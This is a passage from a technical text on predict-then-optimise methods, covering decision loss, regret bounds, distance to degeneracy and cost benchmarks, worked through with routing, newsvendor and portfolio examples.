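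The decision loss is zero as long as the prediction stays in the cone that contains $\mu$. When the prediction crosses into another cone, the loss jumps to the true difference in cost between the two corners, no matter how far past the boundary the prediction has gone.

Elmachtoub and Grigas show that ordinary two-class classification is a special case of predict-then-optimise. Let the decision be a number between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, and let its cost coefficient be either $-1$ or $+1$. The loss is then 0 if the prediction has the right sign and 1 if it has the wrong sign, regardless of the prediction's size. Other linear problems resemble classification with one class per corner of the feasible region, except that some mistakes have a larger loss than others.

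When several decisions tie for best under the predicted costs, the loss needs a rule for which one to score. Elmachtoub and Grigas score the model on the tied decision that is worst under the true costs. Without such a rule, a model could predict zero for every cost, which makes all decisions tie, and be scored on the best of them.

In a road network, many prediction errors can't affect the choice of route. Suppose a city has a five-by-five grid of junctions in which every road leads right or down. Its 40 road segments form 70 routes from the top left to the bottom right, so the 40-dimensional space of predictions divides into 70 cones, one for each route. Passing a block along its top and right sides instead of its left and bottom sides changes the journey time by some amount, and the difference between any two routes is the sum of these amounts over the blocks between them. There are 16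 blocks, so the choice of route depends on only 16 numbers calculated from the 40 predictions. Errors in the remaining 24 dimensions are harmless, however large they are. For example, a model could overestimate every road into a central junction by 5 minutes and underestimate every road out of it by 5 minutes. These errors cancel on any route through the junction, because the route uses one road in and one road out.

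### A larger error with a better decision

Suppose the true costs of two routes are $(10,12)$. One model predicts $(5,20)$, with a squared error of $25+64=89$. The first route has the lower predicted cost and the lower true cost, so choosing it gives a decision loss of 0. Another model predicts $(11.5,11)$, with a squared error of only $2.25+1=3.25$. The second route now has the lower predicted cost, and choosing it gives a decision loss of $12-10=2$.

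If the two errors are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the solver picks the first route as long as $10+e_1<12+e_2$, or $e_1-e_2<2$. Its choice therefore depends only on the difference between the errors. The model with the large error widened the gap between the predicted costs but kept them in the right order, while the other model reversed the order. A prediction of $(60,62)$ has a squared error of 5,000, but the solver still picks the better route.

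A better forecast for one road can therefore lead to a worse route. Suppose a model predicts $(14,17)$, which has a squared error of 41. The two overestimates largely cancel when the solver compares the routes, so it correctly picks the first. Improving the second forecast from 17 to 13 reduces the squared error to 17, but the solver now compares 14 with 13 and picks the wrong route.

This can't happen if every error shrinks in the same proportion. Liu proves that as a prediction moves away from the truth in a fixed direction $\Delta$, the decision loss never falls. Take $0\le s<t$, and let $z_s$ and $z_t$ be the decisions for the predictions $\mu+s\Delta$ and $\mu+t\Delta$. Each is the cheapest for its own prediction:

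$$(\mu+s\Delta)^\top z_s\le(\mu+s\Delta)^\top z_t,\qquad (\mu+t\Delta)^\top z_t\le(\mu+t\Delta)^\top z_s .$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(t-s)\,\Delta^\top(z_t-z_s)\le0$, so $\Delta^\top(z_t-z_s)\le 0$. The first inequality then gives $\mu^\top(z_t-z_s)\ge -s\,\Delta^\top(z_t-z_s)\ge0$, so the true cost of $z_t$ is at least that of $z_s$. When two predictions are wrong in the same direction, the one with the larger error therefore leads to a decision that is no better, but real models seldom differ only in the size of their errors.

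Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate the mismatch with a fitted model. They generate 20 observations of the costs of two routes, with one covariate between 0 and 2. The costs follow curves, but the model has to use a straight line for each route. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the solver picks the wrong route for every covariate value between that crossing and the true one. With another pair of lines, which look nothing like the data, the solver picks the right route all 20 times, because the lines only need to cross between 0.8 and 0.9. Liu gives a similar example, in which a good least-squares fit puts the switch between routes at a covariate value of 4 instead of about 1. Both examples are constructed, so we can't use them to estimate how often a close fit misplaces the switch in practice.

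### A limit on the damage

An error of a given size can do only so much harm. Let $\hat z=z(\hat y)$ be the plug-in decision and $z^*=z(\mu)$ the best one. Adding and subtracting $\hat y$ splits the loss into two parts:

$$\ell(\hat z;\mu)=\mu^\top(\hat z-z^*)=(\mu-\hat y)^\top(\hat z-z^*)+\hat y^\top(\hat z-z^*).$$

The last term is never positive, because $\hat z$ is the cheapest decision at the predicted costs. Dropping it and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, gives

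$$\ell(\hat z;\mu)\ \le\ \lVert e\rVert\,\lVert\hat z-z^*\rVert\ \le\ D\,\lVert e\rVert .$$

Here $D$ is the diameter of the feasible set, the largest distance between any two feasible decisions. The bound holds because if $\hat z$ is worse than $z^*$ but was predicted to be at least as good, the predicted difference between them must be off by at least the amount lost.

For two routes, the corners are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart. With true costs of $(10,12)$, the bound works out as follows.

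| Prediction | Squared error | Size of error | Bound | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(5,20)$ | 89 | 9.43 | 13.34 | 0 |
| $(11.5,11)$ | 3.25 | 1.80 | 2.55 | 2 |
| $(60,62)$ | 5,000 | 70.71 | 100 | 0 |
| $(11,11)$, tie broken wrongly | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |

In the last row the bound equals the loss, so no constant smaller than $D$ would work for this problem. For large errors the bound is useless, because the loss can never exceed the gap between the worst and best feasible decisions, which is 2 here.

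The bound guarantees that the loss shrinks to zero as the prediction errors do. But we can't use it to rank two imperfect models. For example, the prediction $(5,20)$ has a bound five times as high as that of $(11.5,11)$ but a lower loss.

Measuring the size of the error differently sometimes gives a tighter limit. Suppose no prediction in the five-by-five grid is off by more than a minute. A route through the grid has 8 segments, so two routes can differ on at most 16, and the chosen route is at most 16 minutes slower than the best. The formula with $D$ allows about 25 minutes, because the ordinary length of the error can be as large as $\sqrt{40}$ and the diameter is $\sqrt{16}=4$. Liu states the inequality for any norm, a general measure of a vector's length, as long as the error and the decisions are measured with a matching pair of norms.

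### From squared error to regret

A model makes predictions for many different covariates, so what matters is its average performance. Averaging the bound over $X$ shows that regret is at most $D$ times the average size of the error, and Hu and colleagues use a version of this inequality. The average size is in turn no larger than the square root of the average squared size, $\mathbb E\lVert\hat f(X)-f^*(X)\rVert^2$. By the decomposition behind least squares, this last quantity is exactly the model's expected squared error minus the lowest that any predictor could achieve. Therefore

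$$\text{Regret}\ \le\ D\,\sqrt{\ \mathbb E\lVert Y-\hat f(X)\rVert^2-\mathbb E\lVert Y-f^*(X)\rVert^2\ }.$$

Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan (2020), in *Risk Guarantees for End-to-End Prediction and Optimization Processes*, prove this result for any data distribution with finite variance and bounded mean costs. It also covers problems whose cost includes a known convex function of the decision, such as a portfolio with a known risk penalty and uncertain returns. Their proof starts from the regret and shows that a model with regret $\varepsilon$ must have an excess squared error of at least $\varepsilon^2/D^2$. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) cites this result before deriving a counterpart for a training loss that takes the decision problem into account.

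Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan call the result "quite counter-intuitive", because squared-error training uses no information about the optimisation problem. The excess squared error is a sum over the cost coefficients, so a separate model for each road is enough, even though a small change in one road's prediction can change the whole route. Suppose each of the 40 forecasts in the grid has an excess squared error of 0.01, so it is typically about 0.1 minutes from the true mean. Regret is then at most $4\sqrt{0.4}\approx2.5$ minutes. Halving that limit would require reducing the excess squared error to a quarter of its value.

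The guarantee requires a loss whose expected value is minimised by predicting the mean. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan show that absolute error also leads to the right decisions in the limit if the outcomes are symmetrically distributed around their mean. The bridge times are not symmetric, which is why the absolute-error prediction of 20 minutes sent the van the wrong way on wet mornings.

The bound is hard to use because nobody observes the excess squared error directly. On wet mornings, predicting 28 minutes for the bridge gives an expected squared error of $336+16=352$. Only the 16 is excess error, and the bound based on it is $\sqrt2\times4\approx5.7$ minutes. A dispatcher who measures 352 on new data can't tell how much of it a better model would remove. If she puts the full 352 into the formula, she gets a bound of 26.5 minutes, although the actual regret is 2 minutes.

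If the model is misspecified, its excess squared error levels off above zero as the log grows, and so does the bound on regret. Regret may still fall to zero if the remaining errors don't change any decisions, but the bound can't show that.

### Distance to degeneracy

The bound doesn't depend on where the prediction lies within its cone. But the closer the prediction is to a boundary, the smaller the change that can switch the decision. Cost vectors on the boundaries are called degenerate, which means they have several optimal solutions. The distance to degeneracy is the size of the smallest change in a prediction that changes the decision. *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (Liu, Grigas and colleagues, 2023) credits the idea to a 2022 paper by Othman El Balghiti and co-authors.

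There is a formula for it. Suppose the solver picks corner $z_{(j)}$. At the predicted costs, a rival corner $z_{(k)}$ costs $\hat y^\top(z_{(k)}-z_{(j)})$ more. The most efficient way to remove that advantage is to change the prediction directly against $z_{(k)}-z_{(j)}$, and the length of the change required is the advantage divided by the distance between the two corners. The distance to degeneracy is the smallest such length over all rivals:

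$$d(\hat y)=\min_{k\ne j}\ \frac{\hat y^\top\big(z_{(k)}-z_{(j)}\big)}{\lVert z_{(k)}-z_{(j)}\rVert}.$$

For two routes, this distance is the gap between their costs divided by $\sqrt2$. It is 10.6 for the prediction $(5,20)$ and 0.35 for $(11.5,11)$. At the true costs $(10,12)$ it is 1.41, so any prediction less than 1.41 from the true costs leads to the right route.

The runner-up is not always the easiest rival to bring level with the chosen option. In the grid, a route that differs from the chosen one around a single block differs on four segments, a distance of 2. A route that shares no segment with the chosen one differs on 16, a distance of 4. If the first is 2 minutes slower than the chosen route and the second 3 minutes slower, the formula gives 1 for the first and 0.75 for the second. The slower rival is easier to bring level because errors on all 16 segments can help close the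 gap.

If a planner knows that the true mean lies within a radius $r$ of the prediction, and $r$ is smaller than $d(\hat y)$, she can be sure the decision is the best one. More data might improve the prediction for those covariates but could not improve the decision. The radius has to cover the error in the mean of all the costs together, not the spread of actual journey times. Liu, Grigas and colleagues use this test to decide which outcomes are worth observing.

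A prediction can be far from the boundary and still lead to the wrong route. For example, $(20,5)$ is exactly as far from the boundary as $(5,20)$, but it is on the wrong side of it.

The distance at the true costs also helps to explain why regret is often far below the bound. An error changes the decision most easily when two options are nearly tied, which is also when choosing the wrong one adds the least regret. Suppose the true gap between two routes is equally likely to be anything from $-20$ to $20$ minutes, and the predicted gap misses it by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. When the true gap is $g$, the solver picks the wrong route with probability $\Phi(-|g|/4)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and loses $|g|$ minutes when it does. The average regret is 0.2 minutes, whereas the bound from squared error is about 5.7 minutes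 if the errors on the two routes are independent and equally variable.

Halving the standard deviation to 2 cuts the average regret to 0.05 minutes, a quarter of what it was, while the bound only halves. About half as many decisions are wrong, and the wrong ones lose about half as many minutes on average. This assumes near-ties are no more common than other gaps. Hu and colleagues use the same observation to show how quickly regret falls as the log grows.

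### When the decision moves smoothly

Decisions jump because the feasible set has flat sides and corners. With a rounded feasible set they move gradually. An investor who seeks the highest return subject to a limit on variance has such a set, because the limit cuts out an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) in the space of portfolios. El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, study sets that curve by at least some amount $\kappa$ everywhere. For a ball of radius $r$, $\kappa=1/r$. They prove that

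$$\lVert z(\hat y)-z(\mu)\rVert\ \le\ \frac{\lVert\hat y-\mu\rVert}{\kappa\,\min(\lVert\hat y\rVert,\lVert\mu\rVert)} .$$

Substituting this into the earlier inequality $\ell\le\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert\hat z-z^*\rVert$ gives an upper bound on the loss proportional to $\lVert e\rVert^2$, so halving a small error cuts the bound to about a quarter. The exception is a cost vector close to zero, where a slight change can move the decision to the other side of the set.

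On a disc of radius 1, the best decision points directly away from the cost vector, so only the direction of the prediction matters. If the prediction is off by an angle $\theta$, the loss is $\lVert\mu\rVert(1-\cos\theta)$. An error of 10 degrees loses about 1.5 per cent of the best achievable value.

A curved cost has a similar effect, even when the feasible set has flat sides. If the cost is $\varphi(z)+Y^\top z$, where $\varphi$ is known, smooth and strictly convex, the uncertain part is still linear, so the mean is still the right target and the loss against the mean is still the regret. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) gives an exact formula for how the loss changes with the prediction.

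Some constraints are active at the plug-in decision, meaning that they hold with equality, like a budget that the decision uses up. Put the coefficients of the active constraints into the rows of a matrix $J$. A small move $d$ keeps all of them satisfied with equality if $Jd=0$, and such moves are the feasible directions. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $\varphi$ at the decision, which measures how steeply the cost curves in each direction. The theorem states that

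$$\nabla_{\hat y}\,\ell=P\,e,\qquad P=H^{-1}-H^{-1}J^\top\big(JH^{-1}J^\top\big)^{-1}JH^{-1}.$$

The gradient of the decision loss is the prediction error $e$, scaled by the inverse curvature $H^{-1}$ and projected onto the feasible directions. The scaling enlarges the error in directions where the cost is nearly flat and a small change in the prediction moves the decision a long way. The projection then removes any part that would violate an active constraint. The gradient of half the squared error is just $e$, without the scaling or projection.

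The theorem requires $H$ to be positive definite (the cost curves upwards in every direction), the active constraints to be linearly independent, and every active inequality to have a positive multiplier. The multiplier is the rate at which the predicted cost falls as the constraint is loosened. Under these conditions, a sufficiently small change in the prediction does not change which constraints are active.

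To prove this, we differentiate the conditions for an optimum and find that a small change $d\hat y$ in the prediction moves the decision by $-P\,d\hat y$, a standard result in sensitivity analysis. Because $P$ is symmetric, the chain rule gives $-P(\nabla\varphi(\hat z)+\mu)$ as the gradient of the loss. At the plug-in decision, $\nabla\varphi(\hat z)+\hat y+J^\top\lambda=0$ for some vector of multipliers $\lambda$, so $\nabla\varphi(\hat z)+\mu=-e-J^\top\lambda$. Multiplying out the formula for $P$ shows that $PJ^\top=0$, so the term with $\lambda$ disappears and the gradient is $Pe$.

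Because $PJ^\top=0$, any error that is a combination of the rows of $J$ does not change the decision while the active constraints stay the same. Overestimating the roads into a junction and underestimating the roads out of it is an error of this kind, because it corresponds to the row of $J$ for the constraint that as many vans leave the junction as arrive.

### An exact loss for quadratic costs

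If $\varphi$ is quadratic, $H$ is the same everywhere, and the formula for the gradient leads to one for the loss itself. Assume that the same constraints are active at the true costs and at the predicted ones. The decision then moves by exactly $d=\hat z-z^*=-Pe$. Expanding the true cost around $z^*$ gives

$$\ell(\hat z;\mu)=\big(\nabla\varphi(z^*)+\mu\big)^\top d+\tfrac12\,d^\top H d .$$

At the optimum, $\nabla\varphi(z^*)+\mu$ is a combination of the rows of $J$, and $Jd=0$, so the first term is zero. Substituting $d=-Pe$ and using the identity $PHP=P$ gives

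$$\ell(\hat z;\mu)=\tfrac12\,e^\top P H P\,e=\tfrac12\,e^\top P e .$$

Consider an investor who divides one unit of money between two uncorrelated, equally risky assets. The cost is $\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2+Y^\top z$, where the first term is a known penalty for risk and $Y$ is minus the returns. The only constraint is $z_1+z_2=1$, so she may hold a negative amount of one asset by selling it short. Here $H$ is the identity matrix and $J=(1,1)$, which gives

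$$P=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

The error $(1,1)$ understates both returns by the same amount. It gives $Pe=(0,0)$ and a loss of 0, because the investor must hold one unit in total whatever the returns are. The error $(1,-1)$ has the same squared length, 2, but it makes the second asset look better than the first, and it gives $Pe=(1,-1)$ and a loss of 1.

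If both true mean returns are zero, the best split is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, at a cost of $\tfrac14$. With the error $(1,-1)$, the solver chooses $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac32)$, whose true cost is $\tfrac54$, so the loss is $\tfrac54-\tfrac14=1$.

The formula fails when the active constraints change. If the investor can't sell short, the solver stops at $(0,1)$ and the loss is only $\tfrac14$. For errors of the form $t(1,-1)$, the loss is $t^2$ until $t$ reaches $\tfrac12$. After that, the decision stays at $(0,1)$ and the loss at $\tfrac14$ however much worse the prediction gets, just as the decision in a linear problem stays the same while the predicted cost vector remains inside one cone.

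The less curvature the objective has, the more the problem behaves like a linear one. If we replace the risk penalty with $\tfrac h2\lVert z\rVert^2$ and keep the ban on short sales, the solver gradually moves all the money from one asset to the other as the predicted difference in their returns goes from $-h$ to $h$. As $h$ approaches zero, that range shrinks to a point and the solver again jumps between corners.

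Averaged over many occasions with the same active constraints, regret is $\tfrac12\,\mathbb E[e^\top Pe]$, a weighted version of the squared error. With no constraints and equal curvature $h$ in every direction, it is the average of $\lVert e\rVert^2/(2h)$, so the model with the lower excess squared error always has the lower regret. This applies to the factory manager whose loss from missing demand is $(z-Y)^2$, as long as capacity doesn't bind. For the investor with the budget constraint, however, an error of $(3,3)$ causes no regret and an error of $(1,-1)$ does, even though the first has nine times the squared length.

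## The order of costs from perfect foresight to sample averages

Regret compares a decision rule with the best rule that sees the covariates, so it doesn't show whether the covariates were worth using. If the best weather-based rule saves the dispatcher 1 minute a morning over ignoring the weather, a pipeline with 2 minutes of regret does worse than ignoring the weather. To see this, she has to know what good decisions would cost with both less and more information than the covariates provide.

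### Three benchmarks

The benchmarks differ in what the planner knows when she decides:

$$V_{\mathrm{PF}}=\mathbb E\Big[\min_{z\in\mathcal Z}c(z;Y)\Big],\qquad V_{\mathrm{FI}}=\mathbb E\Big[\min_{z\in\mathcal Z}\mathbb E[c(z;Y)\mid X]\Big],\qquad V_{\mathrm{SD}}=\min_{z\in\mathcal Z}\mathbb E[c(z;Y)].$$

$V_{\mathrm{PF}}$ and $V_{\mathrm{FI}}$ are the perfect-foresight and full-information costs from earlier. $V_{\mathrm{SD}}$ is the cost of the best single decision for a planner who knows the probabilities but must make the same decision every time. Sample average approximation (SAA) estimates that decision from the log by choosing the one with the lowest average cost over past outcomes. Under standard conditions, the expected cost of the chosen decision approaches $V_{\mathrm{SD}}$ as the log grows.

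Suppose half of all mornings are wet. The bridge is then clear on 80 per cent of mornings. With perfect foresight, the van takes the bridge on those mornings and the motorway on the others, for an average of $0.8\times20+0.2\times30=22$ minutes. Given only the weather, the van takes the bridge on dry mornings and the motorway on wet ones, for an average of $(24+30)/2=27$ minutes. The best single route is the bridge, which averages 28 minutes.

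The costs always come in this order. For any fixed decision $z'$,

$$\min_{z\in\mathcal Z}\mathbb E[c(z;Y)\mid X]\ \le\ \mathbb E[c(z';Y)\mid X].$$

Averaging over $X$ gives $V_{\mathrm{FI}}\le\mathbb E[c(z';Y)]$. This holds for every $z'$, including the best single decision, so $V_{\mathrm{FI}}\le V_{\mathrm{SD}}$. For the other inequality, let $z^*(X)$ be the full-information decision. Whatever the outcome, $\min_z c(z;Y)\le c(z^*(X);Y)$, and averaging both sides gives $V_{\mathrm{PF}}\le V_{\mathrm{FI}}$. Hence

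$$V_{\mathrm{PF}}\le V_{\mathrm{FI}}\le V_{\mathrm{SD}}.$$

The proof assumes that the averages exist and the minima are attained. The cost need not be linear or convex, and the decisions can be restricted to whole numbers. The same reasoning shows that adding a covariate can't raise the full-information cost, since a planner who knows the probabilities can always ignore it.

$V_{\mathrm{FI}}$ equals $V_{\mathrm{SD}}$ exactly when one decision is best for almost every value of the covariates. This holds if the covariates are independent of the outcome, but it can also hold when they predict the outcome well. If the bridge jammed on 20 per cent of wet mornings instead of 30 per cent, its average travel time on wet mornings would be 28 minutes, still less than the motorway's 30 minutes. The weather would help to predict the travel time, but the van would take the bridge either way. Hu and colleagues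 observe that the gap between $V_{\mathrm{FI}}$ and $V_{\mathrm{SD}}$ grows as the covariates explain more of the uncertainty. This is only a tendency, because explaining more of the uncertainty lowers the expected cost only if it changes a decision.

$V_{\mathrm{PF}}$ equals $V_{\mathrm{FI}}$ exactly when the decision that is best on average, given the covariates, is also best for almost every outcome that can follow. Bertsimas and Kallus give the case in which the covariates determine the outcome. Equality also holds when the remaining uncertainty doesn't change which decision is best, for example if a jammed bridge took 29 minutes and so was still faster than the motorway.

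### What information is worth

The difference $V_{\mathrm{SD}}-V_{\mathrm{FI}}$ is the value of the covariates, and $V_{\mathrm{FI}}-V_{\mathrm{PF}}$ is the value of removing the uncertainty that remains once the planner has seen them. In the van example, these are 1 minute and 5 minutes respectively. A live camera on the bridge could therefore save up to 5 minutes a morning beyond the 1 minute saved by knowing the weather.

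Stochastic programming, the branch of optimisation that handles random quantities, had its own measures long before covariates became common in this work. One of these, the expected value of perfect information, is $V_{\mathrm{SD}}-V_{\mathrm{PF}}$. It equals the sum of the two gaps, or 6 minutes for the van. Sandıkçı, Kong and Schaefer (2009), in *A Hierarchy of Bounds for Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs*, describe it as the most a decision maker would pay for accurate information about the future.

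The value of the stochastic solution, the subject of Birge (1982), in *The value of the stochastic solution in stochastic linear programs*, measures the harm done by planning for the average outcome. If $\bar z$ is the plug-in decision for the overall mean $\mathbb E[Y]$, then

$$\text{value of the stochastic solution}=\mathbb E[c(\bar z;Y)]-V_{\mathrm{SD}} .$$

This is never negative, because $\bar z$ is itself a single decision. The underlying inequalities go back to Madansky's *Inequalities for Stochastic Linear Programming Problems* (1960). Sandıkçı and colleagues note that the inequalities also hold when some decisions must be whole numbers, and they treat the cost of $\bar z$ as infinite if it violates a constraint in some scenario.

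With linear costs, the value of the stochastic solution is zero because the mean is enough to find the best decision. With other costs, it has a close counterpart for pipelines with covariates, which is the regret of a pipeline that predicts the conditional mean exactly. We get this regret by making the same comparison for each $x$, using the conditional mean instead of the overall mean, and then averaging over $X$.

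### Where the pipeline falls

A pipeline bases its decisions on the covariates, so its expected cost on new cases is at least $V_{\mathrm{FI}}$. But this cost can exceed $V_{\mathrm{SD}}$ even if the predictor is perfect.

The newsvendor in the earlier example loses 9 for each paper short and 1 for each paper left over. Half of the days are quiet, with demand uniform between 0 and 20, and the other half are busy, with demand uniform between 20 and 40. She knows which kind of day it is before she orders. The best order is the 0.9 quantile of demand, so she should order 18 on quiet days and 38 on busy ones, at an average cost of 9. If she ignores the type of day, demand is uniform between 0 and 40, and the best order is 36, at an average cost of 18. If she orders the conditional mean, predicted perfectly by a pipeline, she orders 10 on quiet days and 30 on busy ones, at an average cost of 25.

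The newsvendor would do better to ignore the forecast and order 36 papers every day, even though the predictor is good by the usual measure. The variance of demand is 133.3 overall and 33.3 within each type of day, so the predictor explains 75 per cent of the variance ($R^2=0.75$), the most that any predictor based on the type of day can explain.

The result changes if both kinds of mistake cost 5.

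| Decision rule | Cost with $b=9$, $o=1$ | Cost with $b=o=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 0 |
| Full information | 9 | 25 |
| Pipeline with exact conditional mean | 25 | 25 |
| Best single order | 18 | 50 |
| Order the overall mean, 20 | 50 | 50 |

With equal unit costs, the pipeline does as well as any rule based on the type of day, and costs half as much as the best single order. Its predictions and its $R^2$ are the same in both columns. Whenever $b+o=10$, the full-information cost is $bo$, the best single order costs $2bo$, and the pipeline costs 25. The pipeline therefore costs less than the best single order if $2bo>25$, which holds until one kind of mistake costs about 5.8 times as much as the other. Beyond that ratio, the newsvendor does better to ignore the forecast.

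The last row of the table gives a value of the stochastic solution of $50-18=32$ when $b=9$ and $o=1$. Knowing the type of day lowers the pipeline's cost from 50 to 25, but this is still above the stochastic solution's 18 because the pipeline plans around a mean.

More information can even make a perfectly trained pipeline worse. Suppose that the van has the late penalty of 100 for any journey over 45 minutes, and that 80 per cent of mornings are wet. Without the weather, the model predicts a bridge time of $0.2\times24+0.8\times32=30.4$ minutes, so the van always takes the motorway, at a cost of 30. With the weather, the model predicts 24 minutes for dry mornings and sends the van over the bridge, where the expected cost with the penalty is 34. The average cost rises from 30 to 30.8, although the predictions are more accurate. The motorway is best in all weathers, so a planner who uses the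 weather information properly gains nothing from it.

With linear costs, exact conditional means would bring the pipeline down to $V_{\mathrm{FI}}$. Only errors in the predictions can then push its cost above that of the best single decision. SAA is itself a simple pipeline in this case, since the average cost of a decision over the log is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i^\top z=\bar y^\top z,$$

where $\bar y$ is the average outcome. SAA thus uses $\bar y$ as its prediction on every occasion. Adding covariates lets the prediction vary, but leaves less data for estimating each value.

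Suppose the bridge jams on 20 per cent of mornings whatever the day of the week, so it averages 28 minutes and is the better road. The log covers 50 mornings, ten for each weekday. SAA picks the motorway if more than a quarter of all 50 mornings had jams, which has probability 0.19. A dispatcher who predicts each weekday separately makes the same mistake if more than a quarter of that weekday's ten mornings had jams, which has probability 0.32. Each mistake adds 2 minutes to the trip on average, so the expected regret is 0.37 minutes for SAA and 0.64 minutes for the dispatcher's pipeline.

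Both problems appear in Bertsimas and Kallus's shipment-planning simulation, which had five warehouses and twelve locations. With fewer than about 64 observations, SAA generally beat the methods that used covariates. With more data, the costs of SAA and the plug-in decision both levelled off above the full-information cost. Bertsimas and Kallus then fixed the number of observations at 16,384 and varied how informative the covariates were about the outcome. The plug-in decision did far worse than SAA when the covariates were uninformative, but it came close to perfect foresight and beat most of the other methods when the covariates determined the outcome.

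The better method can also vary within a single problem. *Prescribe-then-Select* (2025) suggests that point predictions often do well where the covariates leave little variance in the outcome, while methods that account for uncertainty, such as SAA, may do better where the variance is high.

### The loss that no predictor removes

Expected decision loss is regret plus the gap $V_{\mathrm{FI}}-V_{\mathrm{PF}}$, which is the same for every rule. In the first newsvendor example, the pipeline's expected loss is 25, of which 16 is regret and 9 is the gap, which no forecast based on the type of day could remove.

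With linear costs, we can write the second part in terms of the conditional mean. Let $v(y)=\min_{z\in\mathcal Z}y^\top z$ be the optimal value, meaning the lowest cost achievable at the cost vector $y$. As before, $z(\hat y)$ is the decision for the prediction $\hat y$, and $\mu$ is the true conditional mean. Then

$$\mathbb E[\ell(z(\hat y);Y)\mid x]=\mu^\top z(\hat y)-\mathbb E[v(Y)\mid x]=\underbrace{\mu^\top z(\hat y)-v(\mu)}_{\text{regret at }x}+\underbrace{v(\mu)-\mathbb E[v(Y)\mid x]}_{\text{no predictor removes}} .$$

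The second part doesn't contain $\hat y$. Liu shows that it can't be negative, because $v$ is a minimum of linear functions and so is concave. By Jensen's inequality, $v(\mu)$ is therefore at least the average of $v(Y)$. On wet mornings $v(\mu)$ is 30 minutes and the average of $v(Y)$ is $0.7\times20+0.3\times30=23$, so the difference is the 7 minutes of unavoidable loss found earlier. On dry mornings the values are 24 and 21, so the difference is 3. The average difference over both kinds of morning is 5 minutes, which matches $V_{\mathrm{FI}}-V_{\mathrm{PF}}$.

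In *Regret Equals Covariance*, Aldridge (2026) studies this gap without covariates and calls it regret. The gap is zero exactly when $v$ is affine over the convex hull of the possible outcomes (the outcomes and all their weighted averages). In a linear problem, this means a single decision is best for almost every outcome.

Knowing the outcome helps only if it changes the decision, so the gap is related to how strongly the best decision responds to costs. *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* shows that the covariance between the two gives an upper limit. Adding and subtracting $\mu^\top\mathbb E[z(Y)\mid x]$ gives

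$$v(\mu)-\mathbb E[v(Y)\mid x]=-\mathbb E\big[(Y-\mu)^\top z(Y)\mid x\big]-\big(\mu^\top\mathbb E[z(Y)\mid x]-v(\mu)\big).$$

The first term on the right is minus the covariance between the costs and the best decision in hindsight. The last bracket is never negative, because no decision can cost less than $v(\mu)$ when the costs are $\mu$. On a wet morning the hindsight decision uses the bridge only when it is clear. This happens 70 per cent of the time, and the bridge then takes 12 minutes less than its mean travel time. The gap is therefore at most $0.7\times12=8.4$ minutes, and its actual value is 7.

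The same paper uses the five-by-five grid of roads to measure how much of a pipeline's loss better predictions could remove. The mean cost of each road is a polynomial function of five covariates, and random noise moves the actual cost by up to 50 per cent in either direction. The test compares the exact conditional mean with a linear least-squares model fitted to 1,000 observations, using a million new cases for each degree of the polynomial. The regret columns below show the second loss minus the first.

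| Degree | Expected loss, exact mean | Expected loss, least squares | Regret of least squares | Regret as share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.89 | 3.92 | 0.03 | 1% |
| 2 | 6.37 | 6.54 | 0.17 | 3% |
| 4 | 37.51 | 49.08 | 11.57 | 24% |
| 6 | 383 | 720 | 337 | 47% |
| 8 | 5,462 | 14,849 | 9,387 | 63% |

When the true relation is a straight line, better predictions could remove almost none of the loss. At degree 8, where the straight line fits badly, they could remove nearly two thirds. A planner who doesn't know the exact conditional mean can't use the total loss alone to distinguish these situations.

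### Single samples and averages

The benchmarks are ordered by expected cost, but a planner observes average costs over a limited number of occasions. Some comparisons still hold on every sample. No rule can have a lower average cost than perfect foresight on the same outcomes, because perfect foresight has the lowest possible cost on each one. SAA's decision also has the lowest average cost of any single decision on the log used to choose it, because SAA minimises that average.

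The comparison between full information and a single decision holds only in expectation. In a test over ten wet mornings, the worse rule, always taking the bridge, would do better than taking the motorway if the bridge jammed at most twice, which would happen in about 38 per cent of such tests.

SAA's average cost on its own log, its training cost, is also a poor guide to what its decision will cost in future. Write it as

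$$\hat V_n=\min_{z\in\mathcal Z}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c(z;y_i).$$

For any fixed decision, the average over the log is an unbiased estimate of the expected cost. But SAA picks whichever decision looks cheapest, and a decision may look cheap because the log happened to suit it. Since the expected minimum can't exceed the minimum of the expectations,

$$\mathbb E[\hat V_n]\ \le\ V_{\mathrm{SD}}\ \le\ \mathbb E\big[c(\hat z_{\mathrm{SAA}};Y)\big],$$

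where $\hat z_{\mathrm{SAA}}$ is SAA's decision and $Y$ is a new outcome. The first inequality holds only on average over possible logs. An unlucky log full of jams can give a training cost above $V_{\mathrm{SD}}$. The second holds for every log, because whatever decision SAA returns is a single decision, and none has an expected cost below $V_{\mathrm{SD}}$. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates this optimism to overfitting in machine learning.

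Mak, Morton and Wood (1999) prove in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* that the expected training cost never falls as the log grows. The average over $n+1$ outcomes equals the average of the $n+1$ averages obtained by leaving out one outcome at a time. SAA chooses one decision for all of these smaller logs, which can't cost less than choosing the best decision for each. With a single outcome in the log, SAA chooses the best decision for that outcome, so its expected training cost equals the perfect-foresight cost. As the log grows, the expected training cost therefore rises from $V_{\mathrm{PF}}$ towards $V_{\mathrm{SD}}$.

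The difference can be large for a newsvendor who ignores the type of day. With $b=9$ and $o=1$, a newsvendor using SAA orders a quantity equal to the largest demand in the log when the log has nine days or fewer, and the second largest when it has 19.

| Days in log | Average training cost | Average cost on new days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 40.0 |
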